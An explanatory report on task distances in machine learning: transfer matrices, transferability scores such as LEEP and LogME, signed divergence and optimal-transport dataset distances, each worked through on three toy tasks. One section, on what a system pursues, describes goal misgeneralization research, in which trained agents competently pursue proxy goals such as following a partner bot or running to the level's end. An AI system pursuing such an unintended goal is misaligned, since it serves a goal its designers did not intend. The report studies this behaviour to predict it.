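# Measuring the distance between training tasks to predict generalization

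## What a task distance is and what it should predict

A task distance is a number that measures how different two machine learning tasks are. Researchers use it to predict how a model trained on one task will behave on another. For example, an engineer may want to adapt a network that finds cats and dogs in photographs so that it finds tumours in mammograms. The engineer would benefit from knowing whether the adaptation will succeed before paying for the work. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) gave roughly this example in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, and wrote that such adaptation sometimes works but that nobody had been able to predict when, or how well.

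*Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) surveys the many existing measures and finds little consensus on which is most reliable. This is partly because people use trained models in different ways and care about different results, so a measure that predicts one result well may be useless for another.

### Tasks, transfer and the parts of a network

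In this report, a task is a distribution of inputs together with a way of scoring outputs. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples paired with the right answers, a task is a set of labelled data, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a task is an environment (such as a maze or a video game) with a reward, which is a number the system receives for doing what the designer wants.

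We only have a finite sample from the distribution, so in practice a dataset stands in for the task. Kaarel and co-authors (2024) point out in *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a dataset assembled to represent one task may not be one task to the model. It may combine inputs that the network handles quite differently, or leave out inputs that the network handles in the same way as those included. They think such a mismatch is plausibly the default.

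The source task is the one a model trained on, and the target task is the one people then use or test it on. Transfer is how training on the source task affects performance on the target task. Training first on a source task very different from the target may make a model worse at the target. Researchers call this negative transfer.

Most networks in this literature have two parts. The earlier layers, the feature extractor g, turn an input x into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer, the head h, turns the features into an answer, so the whole network computes h(g(x)). One can discard the head and keep the feature extractor. A probe network is a fixed, already trained network used to compare tasks. Since both tasks pass through the same network, differences in the result come from the tasks, not the models. *Task2Vec* (2019) uses a probe network to describe a task as a list of numbers.

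Data are in distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out of distribution otherwise. A network can be much less accurate on out-of-distribution data even when they look like the training data to a person. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a network trained first on ImageNet, a photograph collection, and then on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 98% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 82% of the images in STL, another photograph collection. A task distance should predict drops like this one.

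### Three toy tasks

Real tasks are too big to work through by hand, so the later sections apply each measure to three very small ones. Every input is a single number and every answer is "yes" or "no".

| | Inputs labelled "no" | Inputs labelled "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 5 |
| Task 2 | 4, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Task 3 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |

Task 2 has the same inputs as Task 1 but with the labels swapped. Task 3 is Task 1 with every input increased by 1. Which of the two is closer to Task 1 depends on what the distance is used for.

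### Three uses of a trained model

Retraining only a model's head, also known as linear probing, is the way to adapt it that takes the least compute. The features stay frozen, so success depends on whether they already contain what the target task needs. Fine-tuning the whole network adjusts every layer, so the features are only a starting point. In zero-shot use, the model is applied to the target task with its old head and no further training. Wang and colleagues list further variants, such as keeping the network frozen and learning a short prompt for it, but these three show why one has to specify the use before defining a distance.

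Kumar and colleagues compared retraining only the head of a pretrained network with fine-tuning the whole network, using ten pairs of datasets. They trained on one dataset from each pair, then tested on new data of the same kind and on shifted data. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than head retraining on the same kind of data (85% versus 83%), but lower accuracy on shifted data (59% versus 66%). They also proved how this happens in a simple two-layer linear network. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the training inputs span, and the head and features adjust to each other on those inputs. Inputs that point in other directions keep their old features, but the head is now fitted to the changed ones, so the network makes errors on them. Retraining the head first and then fine-tuning everything avoids most of the damage, and it outperformed both methods in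 their experiments.

The result requires good pretrained features and a large shift. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning can win when the pretrained network is weaker or the two datasets are nearly identical. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite ordering. They adapted an image model to one domain of DomainNet, which shows objects in different styles such as clip art, drawings and photographs, and tested it on the other domains. Head retraining gave the lowest accuracy, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. Kumar and colleagues also used DomainNet as one of their ten datasets, so the choice of data alone does not explain the reversal. The difference in pretrained networks may explain it. Li and colleagues also report the peak accuracy during training rather than the final accuracy, but this probably matters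 less, because Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning was less accurate than head retraining throughout training wherever their conditions held.

A task distance computed only from two datasets cannot reflect the choice of procedure that follows, yet that choice moved accuracy by seven points one way in one study and twelve points the other way in another. Closeness to familiar data did not reliably predict better results either. The models that Li and colleagues adapted to real photographs, the domain nearest to the pretraining data, did worse on the remaining domains (64%) than those they adapted to infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%). Some of that difference may be an artefact, since a model adapted to quick drawings is not tested on them.

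It is well established that fine-tuned language models transfer better between linguistically similar languages. A model can also be prompted with worked examples in one language and asked to do the task in another, which is close to zero-shot use because its weights don't change. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested whether similarity also predicts transfer under this kind of prompting, using four kinds of similarity (syntactic, genetic, phonological and featural) and testing each model and benchmark separately. Only a few combinations showed even low to moderate correlations, and those were inconsistent. Language distances that help predict transfer after fine-tuning therefore seem to be of little use for predicting it under prompting.

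### Whether a system performs, and what it pursues

So far the outcome to predict has been performance, meaning accuracy or reward on the target task. In reinforcement learning, it also matters which goal the system pursues, because a system may keep all its skill in a new environment but use it for the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent trained to collect a coin instead ran to the end of the game level and ignored the coin. Capability generalization refers to whether the system still acts competently, and goal generalization to which goal its competent behaviour serves.

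*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of both failures. An agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visits them in the correct order, so the agent does well by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although it could see its reward. It did worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

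Definitions of goal misgeneralization have to rest on behaviour, because nobody can directly observe a network's goal. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the observed behaviour is more probable if the policy is an agent maximizing some reward or a device that optimizes nothing. If the agent explanation is more probable on average while the intended reward is low, the goal has misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would be enough for it to achieve that goal. Without this condition, a system that does something else because it lacks the ability to do what its designers wanted would count as having the wrong goal. Neither definition requires a goal represented inside the network, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

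The two outcomes can move in opposite directions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of its surroundings and a separate estimate of reward. Improving the model of the surroundings makes the system more competent in new places, but if the reward estimate is systematically biased, it also makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

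This is a particular problem for task distances, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) provides terms for describing it. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is then a proxy goal, which is an unintended goal that earns about as much reward during training as the intended one. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing environment, because the two goals lead to different rewards there. In a non-distinguishing maze, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes going to the corner.

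Suppose that all the training mazes are non-distinguishing, and that two mice earn equal rewards in them, but one learns to seek cheese and the other learns to seek corners. The distance between the training mazes and the new mazes is the same for both mice, so it cannot predict where each will go, although it may predict how well they find their way. Predicting where they go requires some information about the learner, such as which features it learns most readily or what it trained on before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) therefore use an agent's whole sequence of training stages, rather than a distance, to predict which of two objects it will go to in mazes unlike those it trained in.

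### Why most of these numbers are not metrics

In mathematics, a distance, or metric, d must meet three requirements. It is never negative, and is zero only between a thing and itself. It is symmetric, so d(A, B) = d(B, A). It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), so a detour through B is never shorter than the direct route from A to C.

Symmetry is the doubtful one. Achille and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn a simple task from a complex one than the reverse, and that a task distance should reflect this. Their clearest case is a merged dataset containing tasks A and B, with a marker on each input for the task it belongs to. A model that has mastered the merged set needs almost nothing more to do A alone. A model that has mastered only A still has all of B to learn. They define the distance from A to B as

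d(A → B) = max over p_A of min over p_B of K(p_B | p_A).

Here p_A and p_B range over the simplest models that best balance error and complexity on their task, and K(p_B | p_A) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces p_B when given p_A. The distance is how much must be added to the least helpful good solution to A to reach the nearest good solution to B. It is never negative and obeys the triangle inequality up to a constant. It cannot be computed in general, and the version that Achille and colleagues built for neural networks lacks several of these properties.

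Transfer is also asymmetric in experiments. *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets* (2021) found, on both real and synthetic data, that transfer from a hard task to an easy one differs from transfer in the other direction. *Task2Vec* defines both a symmetric and an asymmetric score. The symmetric score matches the biological taxonomy when the tasks are to tell species apart, but it is poorly suited to choosing a model to start from. The asymmetric score is meant for that choice. Because it can be negative, the paper describes it as "improperly called a 'distance'", though the name has stuck.

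### What the measures inspect

Kaarel and co-authors list twelve ways to compare tasks and group them by whether one inspects a model's activations (the numbers its layers produce on an input), its learning or its weights. They remark that the boundary between the last two is loose. The grouping below gives gradients and measured transfer their own headings and adds the measures that Wang and colleagues describe as needing no model.

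| What one inspects | An example of the comparison | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The cost of moving one dataset's points onto the other's | Both datasets, no trained model |
| Activations | The gap between a middle layer's average activations on each task | One trained model and inputs from both tasks |
| Gradients | The angle between the weight changes that would reduce each task's error fastest | One model and scored examples |
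| Weights | The overlap between the small sets of weights that matter most for each task | Fine-tuned copies, or many trials with parts switched off |
| Measured transfer | Performance on one task after training on the other | A training run for every ordered pair |

Measured transfer is the most direct method. For example, in *Transfer learning and generalization qua capability*, Gritsevskiy and Popper fine-tuned language models on 200 additions and then 10 subtractions, and compared the result with a model fine-tuned on the 10 subtractions alone. The other rows list methods meant to give similar information with less work, and some are also meant to show why two tasks are related. One of the activation methods trains a simple classifier on a model's activations to tell true English sentences from false ones, then tests it on Spanish sentences. If the classifier still works, the model presumably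 represents truth in much the same way in both languages.

Kaarel and co-authors hope this kind of work could lead to a standard unit of "generalization distance" that applies across tasks and across kinds of system, including humans. One could then compare how far a person and a given model generalize, and perhaps extrapolate when the model will catch up. They also warn that, for most of the measures they list, a similarity score for one pair of tasks is informative only when compared with the scores of other pairs. Even the order of the scores may be wrong in places while the clusters are still right. These measures are therefore still far from providing a standard unit. Defining one would at least require fixing how much fine-tuning or prompting is allowed, given how much the way a model is used changes the outcome. Their post is a list of proposals, which they say they wrote quickly,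 and it tests none of them.

### The order of work

Anyone using a task distance should first define the outcome it should predict, precisely enough that two people would measure it the same way. The outcome could be accuracy on the target task after retraining the head on a thousand examples, or the share of new mazes in which the mouse goes to the cheese. The choice of distance measure comes next and depends partly on when it will be used. Wang and colleagues note that statistics that take little compute are preferable before training, that gradients become available during training, and that accuracy itself can be measured afterwards, though this takes a lot of compute and leaves little to predict.

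To test the measure, one computes it for many pairs of tasks, records the actual outcome for each pair, and checks whether both rank the pairs in the same order. The usual check is a rank correlation, which runs from -1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. When real outcomes take too many resources to measure, Kaarel and co-authors suggest starting with artificial tasks whose relationship is known in advance. Each task might be to say whether a certain subset of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones. The true similarity of two such tasks could then be the overlap between their subsets. A measure that fails to reflect this overlap would be hard to trust on larger tasks.

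## Measuring transfer directly, and estimating it without training

The most direct way to measure transfer between two tasks is to train a model on one and test it on the other. This is quick on the toy tasks. A classifier trained on Task 1 learns a threshold between 1 and 4, say 2.5, and answers "yes" to any larger number. Tested zero-shot, it gets every answer right on Task 3 and every answer wrong on Task 2, where the labels are reversed.

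Retraining the head can reverse such a result. A new head trained on the four examples of Task 2 would learn to answer "yes" below the threshold instead of above it, raising accuracy from 0% to 100%.

### Transfer as a share of the target's own gain

A raw score on the target task is hard to interpret, since the same accuracy may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Researchers therefore compare it with two reference points: the model before any fine-tuning, and the model after training on the target task itself. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, uses this formula for language models:

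U(s → t) = (L_base − L_s→t) / max(L_base − L_self, 0.01).

Every L is a loss on the target task t, so lower is better. L_base is the original model's loss, L_s→t is the loss after training on the source task s, and L_self is the loss after training on t itself. U is the reduction in loss from training on s, as a fraction of the reduction from training on t.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 on the target task, and training on the target lowers it to 1.0. If training on a source lowers the target loss to 1.3, that source has a transfer of 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.7. A source that raises the loss to 2.2 has a transfer of −0.2, which is negative transfer. Transfer can exceed 1 if the source is better training material than the target's own data.

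The 0.01 in the formula is for targets on which training barely lowers the loss. If training on the target lowers the loss by only 0.001, a source that lowers it by 0.003 would otherwise get a transfer of 3, most of it probably noise. Ratios of this kind remain unstable when the denominator is small. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that its score, based on relative gains in accuracy, is sensitive when the original accuracy is low. Excluding the low-accuracy cases changed the values, but the main pattern remained.

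Sweeney also tried a real version of Task 2. He trained a language model on at most 200 examples to answer "No" when the right answer was yes and "Yes" when it was no, then evaluated it on the normal labels. U was about 0.7, even though one would expect negative transfer. Before training, the model gave "Yes" a probability of only about 5% where it was correct and spread the rest over its whole vocabulary. Training on swapped labels taught it to answer with one of the two words, so "Yes" rose to about 30% and "No" to about 60%. The loss on such a question is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right word, so it fell from about 3.0 to 1.2. But the most likely answer was now the wrong one, so the model transferred badly when measured by accuracy instead of loss.

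### Taskonomy

The best-known transfer matrix, a table of measured transfer for every ordered pair of tasks, comes from computer vision. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) covers 26 tasks, including estimating depth, finding edges and classifying scenes. Its dataset contains 4 million indoor images from about 600 buildings, with every image labeled for every task. The main experiments used about 150,000 of these images. Because all the tasks shared the same images, differences in transfer could not come from differences in the inputs.

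Zamir and colleagues trained one network per task and froze its feature extractor. They then trained a small second network to predict the answer to another task from the frozen features, using 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks had. They limited the second network's size and data because a large network with plenty of data could work out the answer from almost any features, or from the raw image, and all sources would then look equally good. Four of the tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, served only as sources, which left 22 targets with 25 possible sources each, or 550 pairs. The researchers also combined several sources for one target. In total, they trained about 3,000 transfer networks in 47,886 GPU hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU.

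Errors in depth and errors in scene type have different scales, so their losses could not be compared directly. Zamir and colleagues used only the order of the results, rather than dividing by the target's own gain. For each target and each pair of sources A and B, they divided the share of test images on which A did better by the share on which B did better. If A does better on 80% of the images and B on the other 20%, this ratio is 4. The ratios for one target form a matrix with a row and a column for each source, and each source's score is its entry in the principal eigenvector, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. If A and B are the only sources, their scores are 0.8 and 0.2, which reproduces the ratio of 4. With more sources, the ratios may conflict, and the scores are a compromise between them.

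This makes different targets comparable, but the scores only rank the sources for a target against each other. Adding another source therefore changes every score, and the best of 25 useless sources still ranks first.

In the matrix, 3D tasks, 2D tasks and tasks about the meaning of a scene formed separate clusters. This structure hardly changed when Zamir and colleagues varied the size of the networks fourfold and the amount of transfer data sixteenfold. Using the matrix to choose source tasks, they could solve a set of ten tasks with about a third of the labelled data and nearly the same performance. Features learned for predicting the direction a surface faces transferred better to depth than depth features did to surface direction, which is surprising because surface direction can be calculated from depth by differentiation.

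Later matrices cover brain scans and languages. In *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of brain scans, recorded while people did things like moving a hand or listening to a story. They measured transfer for all 506 ordered pairs of 23 such states. When they used several sources for one target, the result depended on the combination, which they suggest a table of pairs does not fully describe. *ATLAS* (2025) contains a 30 by 30 matrix for languages, measured on models with 2 billion parameters. English was the best source for many languages, and similarity between two languages strongly predicted transfer. This does not conflict with the weak correlations under prompting, because the *ATLAS* models trained on both languages together.

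### Asymmetry in six negotiation environments

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, built a matrix for reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters separately in each of six negotiation environments, and tested each resulting policy in all six. In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, the two sides divide up items. In Craigslist and Marketplace, they haggle over a price. In Job Interview, they agree on a contract with five terms, and in Calendar, on a meeting time. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in reward relative to the original model, so the diagonal shows the gain in each environment from training in that same environment.

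| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | +0.073 | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | +0.265 | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 |
| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | +0.115 | +0.072 | −0.013 |
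| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | +0.239 | −0.002 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | +0.664 |

No symmetric distance could reproduce this table, because training on Job Interview improves Calendar by 0.072, while training on Calendar makes Job Interview worse by 0.168. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of transfer between languages, gives each language a donor score, which is its average effect on the others, and a recipient score, which is their average effect on it. Scored this way, Job Interview is the second-best donor in the table (+0.026) and the worst recipient (−0.064).

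The two price environments help each other most, and they show that even the direction of an asymmetry can depend on the normalization. In raw score, Craigslist training helps Marketplace more (0.317) than Marketplace training helps Craigslist (0.184). As a share of the target's own training gain, the order reverses, because Marketplace had much more to gain. Craigslist training gives 0.317 / 0.664 = 48% of Marketplace's own gain, and Marketplace training gives 0.184 / 0.265 = 69% of Craigslist's. CaSiNo again shows the problem with small denominators. Job Interview training gives 130% of CaSiNo's own gain, but that gain is only 0.027, and the original model's score on CaSiNo had a standard deviation of 0.014 over repeated tests.

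The rows also reflect differences in how the policies were trained. The Craigslist and Marketplace policies learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning began, and the other four did not, so some of the patterns that seem to come from haggling may come from the worked examples.

Hua and colleagues used the matrix to choose the order in which to train a single model on all six environments. They put Calendar first, so that training on it could not damage skills learned later, and Job Interview last, because training on other environments tends to damage performance on it. The final model had an average reward of 0.627, compared with 0.58 for a random order and 0.56 for a deliberately bad one. They tried only one order of each kind, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

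### The worst loss after training on the source

A matrix entry usually comes from one trained model, or from an average over a few. Someone who plans to deploy a policy may care more about how badly it could go. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, define the signed divergence from environment A to environment B as

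D(A → B) = max over π in Π(A) of [J(A, π) − J(B, π)].

Here J(A, π) is the performance of policy π in A, and Π(A) is the set of policies that training in A might produce, for example with different random seeds or at different checkpoints. The divergence is the largest drop in performance for any of these policies when it is moved from A to B without further training. It is negative if all of them do better in B.

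The toy tasks show why the set matters. Every threshold between 1 and 4 is perfect on Task 1, and the one training produces may depend on chance. With a threshold of 2.5, the classifier is also perfect on Task 3, but with 1.5 it wrongly answers "yes" to the input 2 and scores 75%. The divergence from Task 1 to Task 3 is therefore 25 percentage points, although a single training run might well show no loss. The divergence from Task 1 to Task 2 is 100 points whatever the threshold.

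Cho and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with a choice between two actions, a and b. In the first context, a gives a reward of 10 and b gives 0. In the second, a gives 5 and b gives 8. One policy always takes a, and another always takes b. Moving from the first context to the second, the a-policy loses 5 and the b-policy gains 8, so the divergence is 5. Moving from the second to the first, the a-policy gains 5 and the b-policy loses 8, so the divergence is 8. An engineer who can tolerate a loss of 6 should therefore train in the first context. A symmetric distance gives no reason to prefer the first context and may lead the engineer to choose the second.

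The divergence compares a policy's performance at the target with its own performance at the source, so it takes little compute to evaluate because it doesn't require finding the best possible policy for the target. For the same reason, a small divergence doesn't guarantee good performance. A policy that earns nothing anywhere has a divergence of zero. Cho and colleagues partly address this by proving a bound for environments that share the same set of policies. A policy's shortfall from the best in the set at the target is at most its shortfall at the source plus the divergences in both directions. In the example, the a-policy is the best one in the first context, so the bound on its shortfall in the second is 0 + 5 + 8 = 13. The true shortfall is 8 − 5 = 3, so the bound can be loose.

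They also prove that two environments can have zero divergence even if their dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, differ as much as possible. The proof uses an example with three states. From the start state, every action leads to a safe state, where the policy stays and collects a reward of 1 at each step. The third state cannot be reached. Its actions would all lead to the safe state in one environment and back to the start in the other, so the transition probabilities there differ by the largest possible amount. The policy still earns the same reward in both environments because it never visits that state.

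Distances between dynamics can greatly underestimate transfer. The signed divergence avoids this by depending on the policies as well as the environments. However, it measures how certain policies transfer, so it may be a poor measure of how similar the tasks are. For example, pushing a box from left to right is the mirror image of pushing it from right to left, but Cho and colleagues point out that their divergence is large if the policies do not exploit the symmetry.

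### LEEP, H-score and LogME

Transferability scores are meant to estimate the result of adapting a model without doing the adaptation. They need a trained source model and labelled data from the target task. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) proposed one for classifiers, the log expected empirical prediction, which keeps the source classifier unchanged and maps its predictions to the target task's labels.

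1. Run the source model θ on every target input x_i and record the probability θ(x_i)_z that it gives to each of its old labels z. The old labels may make no sense for the new inputs, which does not matter.
2. Work out how the new labels go with the old ones. The joint frequency P̂(y, z) is the sum of θ(x_i)_z over the examples whose true label is y, divided by the number of examples n. Dividing by the total frequency of z gives P̂(y | z), the probability of the new label y given the old label z.
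3. Predict each new label by way of the old ones, and average the logarithm of the probability that the true label receives:

LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log [ Σ_z P̂(y_i | z) θ(x_i)_z ].

The score is never above 0, and higher is better. Suppose we apply a Task 1 classifier to Task 2, and it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on every input. It prefers "yes" for the inputs 4 and 5, whose true label is now "no". The joint frequency of a true "no" and an old "yes" is (0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.45, and the total frequency of an old "yes" is 0.5, so P̂(no | yes) = 0.9. The translated prediction for the input 4 gives the true label a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This probability is the same for the other three inputs, so the score is log 0.82, or about −0.20.

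Task 1 also scores −0.20 with this classifier. If the classifier is completely certain of its answers, both tasks score 0, the best possible value, even though the model gets everything wrong zero-shot on one of them. This is correct for LEEP's purpose, because retraining the head would fix the swap, but it means the score doesn't predict zero-shot accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP is never higher than the best retrained head's average log-likelihood on the same data, as long as the translated classifier is among the heads considered. LEEP can be much lower because it uses the features only through the old classifier's answers. Suppose a new task has the inputs of Task 1 but only 0 has the label "no". A new head could place its threshold at 0.5 and classify all four inputs correctly. The old classifier gives 0 and 1 the same answer, so no translation can separate them, and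 LEEP is only −0.35 even if the old classifier is completely certain of its answers.

The other two scores use the features directly. The H-score, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares how far apart the classes lie with how much the features vary overall:

H = tr( cov(g(x))⁻¹ cov(E[g(x) | y]) ).

Here g(x) are the features, E[g(x) | y] is their average within a class, cov is the covariance, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, H is the share of the variance that lies between classes. For example, if the feature is the input number, its variance in Task 1 is 4.25. The class averages, 0.5 and 4.5, have a variance of 4, so H = 4 / 4.25 = 0.94.

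You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, place a linear head with weights w on the features F and calculate how probable the target labels y are, averaged over all possible heads:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(w) p(y | F, w) dw.

Both probabilities on the right are normal distributions. The spread of one sets how large the weights tend to be, and the spread of the other sets how much the labels scatter around the head's predictions. You and colleagues choose the two spreads that maximize the result. LogME is the logarithm of this maximum, divided by the number of examples. For classification, they turn each class into a column of ones and zeros and average the score over the columns. They average over heads instead of taking the best one because, with many features, some head will fit almost any labels. Unlike LEEP, LogME also works for models trained without labels and for targets that are numbers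 rather than classes.

This table compares the measures on the toy tasks. The Task 1 classifier is fully certain, with a threshold of 2.5 and the input number as its only feature. The signed divergence covers every threshold between 1 and 4 instead of only 2.5.

| From Task 1 to | Task 2 (labels swapped) | Task 3 (inputs shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Signed divergence in accuracy | 100 points | 25 points |
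| Accuracy with a retrained head | 100% | 100% |
| LEEP | 0 | 0 |
| H-score | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| LogME | −0.59 | −0.74 |

LEEP and the H-score rate the two targets equally, as does retraining the head. LogME scores the swapped task higher, which reverses the zero-shot order. Its linear model has no constant term, so shifting the inputs makes the labels harder to fit. Swapping the labels only exchanges two label columns before LogME averages over them, which leaves the score unchanged.

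### Cost, chance and circularity

The number of ordered pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks, so full matrices soon require a lot of compute. The scores require much less, so computing many of them is practical. LEEP takes one pass of the target data through the source model, and You and colleagues report that LogME is up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning. In *Transfer Risk Map*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate LEEP separately for each pixel position in brain scans and use the results to decide where in the image fine-tuning should concentrate.

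Measured transfer also depends on how much training on the target task follows training on the source task. Zamir and colleagues kept this second stage small so that differences between sources would show. Nguyen and colleagues note that fine-tuning a whole network to convergence could in principle remove the network's dependence on the source task.

Transfer results also depend on the random seed, but few matrices include a measure of this variation. Hua and colleagues report spreads from testing the same trained policies repeatedly, which do not measure how much the matrix would change if the policies were retrained. Sweeney repeated the experiments on answer words with three seeds. On one dataset, a method for predicting the best of five sources was right for five, three and four of the six targets for the three seeds, respectively. The seed also changed the examples that the method used,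 so differences between training runs account for only part of this variation.

The more basic objection to direct measurement is that it is circular, because it requires training a model on the source and testing it on the target, which is the result it was supposed to forecast. Cho and colleagues, for example, simulated a pole balancing on a cart, with 400 combinations of pole length and cart mass, and trained five policies for a million steps each on every combination. Testing each policy on all the combinations showed that 31 well-chosen sources would have been enough to keep the loss within their tolerance everywhere, but they had trained on all 400 to find this out.

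A direct measurement of transfer can serve as a forecast only if it carries over to cases that nobody has measured yet. Zamir and colleagues tested this by ranking their source networks on the indoor images and then fine-tuning the same networks on two other photograph collections. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.82 for one collection and 0.86 for the other. Hua and colleagues similarly used transfer between single environments to plan a longer training sequence.

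The transferability scores are less circular because they replace the adaptation with a short calculation, but they still require labelled target data. They are of little use for zero-shot transfer, because anyone who has the trained model and the labelled data can measure zero-shot accuracy directly, in the same single pass that LEEP requires.

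## Comparing the data with optimal transport

LEEP, the H-score and LogME all need a model that has already trained on the source task. An engineer could compute a distance between datasets from the data alone, before training anything. The best-known distances of this kind use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

### The cheapest way to move a distribution

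One can think of a dataset as piles of sand, one at each data point, that together weigh 1. A transport plan specifies how much sand π_ij goes from point x_i in one dataset to point x′_j in the other. The amounts leaving x_i must add up to its pile, and the amounts arriving at x′_j must add up to the pile required there. The p-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(α, β) = (min over π of Σ_ij π_ij d(x_i, x′_j)^p)^(1/p).

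Here α and β are the two distributions, and d is a distance between inputs, such as the ordinary straight-line distance.

On a line, matching the points in order is always an optimal plan. Adding 1 to each input of Task 1 (0, 1, 4, 5) gives the inputs of Task 3 (1, 2, 5, 6), so the distance is 1. Leaving the 1 in place and moving the 0 to 2 is equally good when p = 1 but worse when p = 2, because squaring makes one move of 2 count more than two moves of 1. Tasks 1 and 2 have identical inputs, so the distance between them is 0.

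Unlike a measure of overlap, the Wasserstein distance reflects how far apart the points are. If Task 3 were Task 1 shifted by 0.1, the two would share no inputs, but the distance between them would be 0.1. Computing the distance exactly for n points takes time that grows roughly as n³. Many implementations therefore add a small penalty that spreads the plan over more pairs of points, which allows a faster approximation with the Sinkhorn algorithm.

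### Labels as distributions of inputs

A distance between labelled datasets should also take the labels into account, but there is no ready-made distance between "cat" in one dataset and "truck" in another. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) derives one from the inputs. It represents each label by the whole distribution of its inputs, and uses the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions as the distance between the labels. The simplest option the paper considers, representing each label by the average of its inputs, loses too much information. For example, a class with the inputs 2 and 3 has the same average as a class with the inputs 0 and 5, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 2 (with p = 2).

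Matching an example in one dataset with an example in the other then has a cost with two parts, the distance between their inputs and the distance between their labels:

c_ij = d(x_i, x′_j)² + W_2(α_i, α′_j)².

Here α_i is the distribution of all inputs that share the label of example i. The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) is the result of a second transport problem that uses this cost:

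OTDD = (min over π of Σ_ij π_ij c_ij)^(1/2).

*Highly Data Parallelizable Estimation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) uses this form. The formula in the final version of the original paper omits the root and therefore violates the triangle inequality. Without the root, shifting Task 1 by one unit gives a distance of 2, and shifting it by two units gives 8, which is more than the total of 4 for two single shifts. With the root, the distances are √2 and 2√2, which satisfy the inequality.

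Computing every label distance exactly can take a long time, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi also offer a version that treats each class as a normal distribution. The distance between two normal distributions has a closed formula. In one dimension, the squared distance is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi prove that the resulting dataset distance never exceeds the exact one.

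### What a distance of zero means

The label "no" in Task 1 and the label "yes" in Task 2 both stand for the inputs 0 and 1, so the label distance between them is 0. Every example in Task 1 therefore has a match at distance 0 in Task 2, and the OTDD between the two tasks is 0. Between Tasks 1 and 3, every input and every label distribution moves by 1. The squared distance for each match is 1 + 1 = 2, so the OTDD is √2, or about 1.41.

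OTDD is still a metric because it compares datasets after replacing each label's name with the distribution of inputs that have that label. Tasks 1 and 2 divide the inputs into the same two groups and differ only in the groups' names, so they are the same dataset after this replacement.

The distance of 0 between Task 1 and Task 2 is right for someone who will retrain the head, because retraining undoes the swap. It is badly wrong for zero-shot use, because a Task 1 classifier fails completely on Task 2 but does far better on Task 3, which is at distance 1.41.

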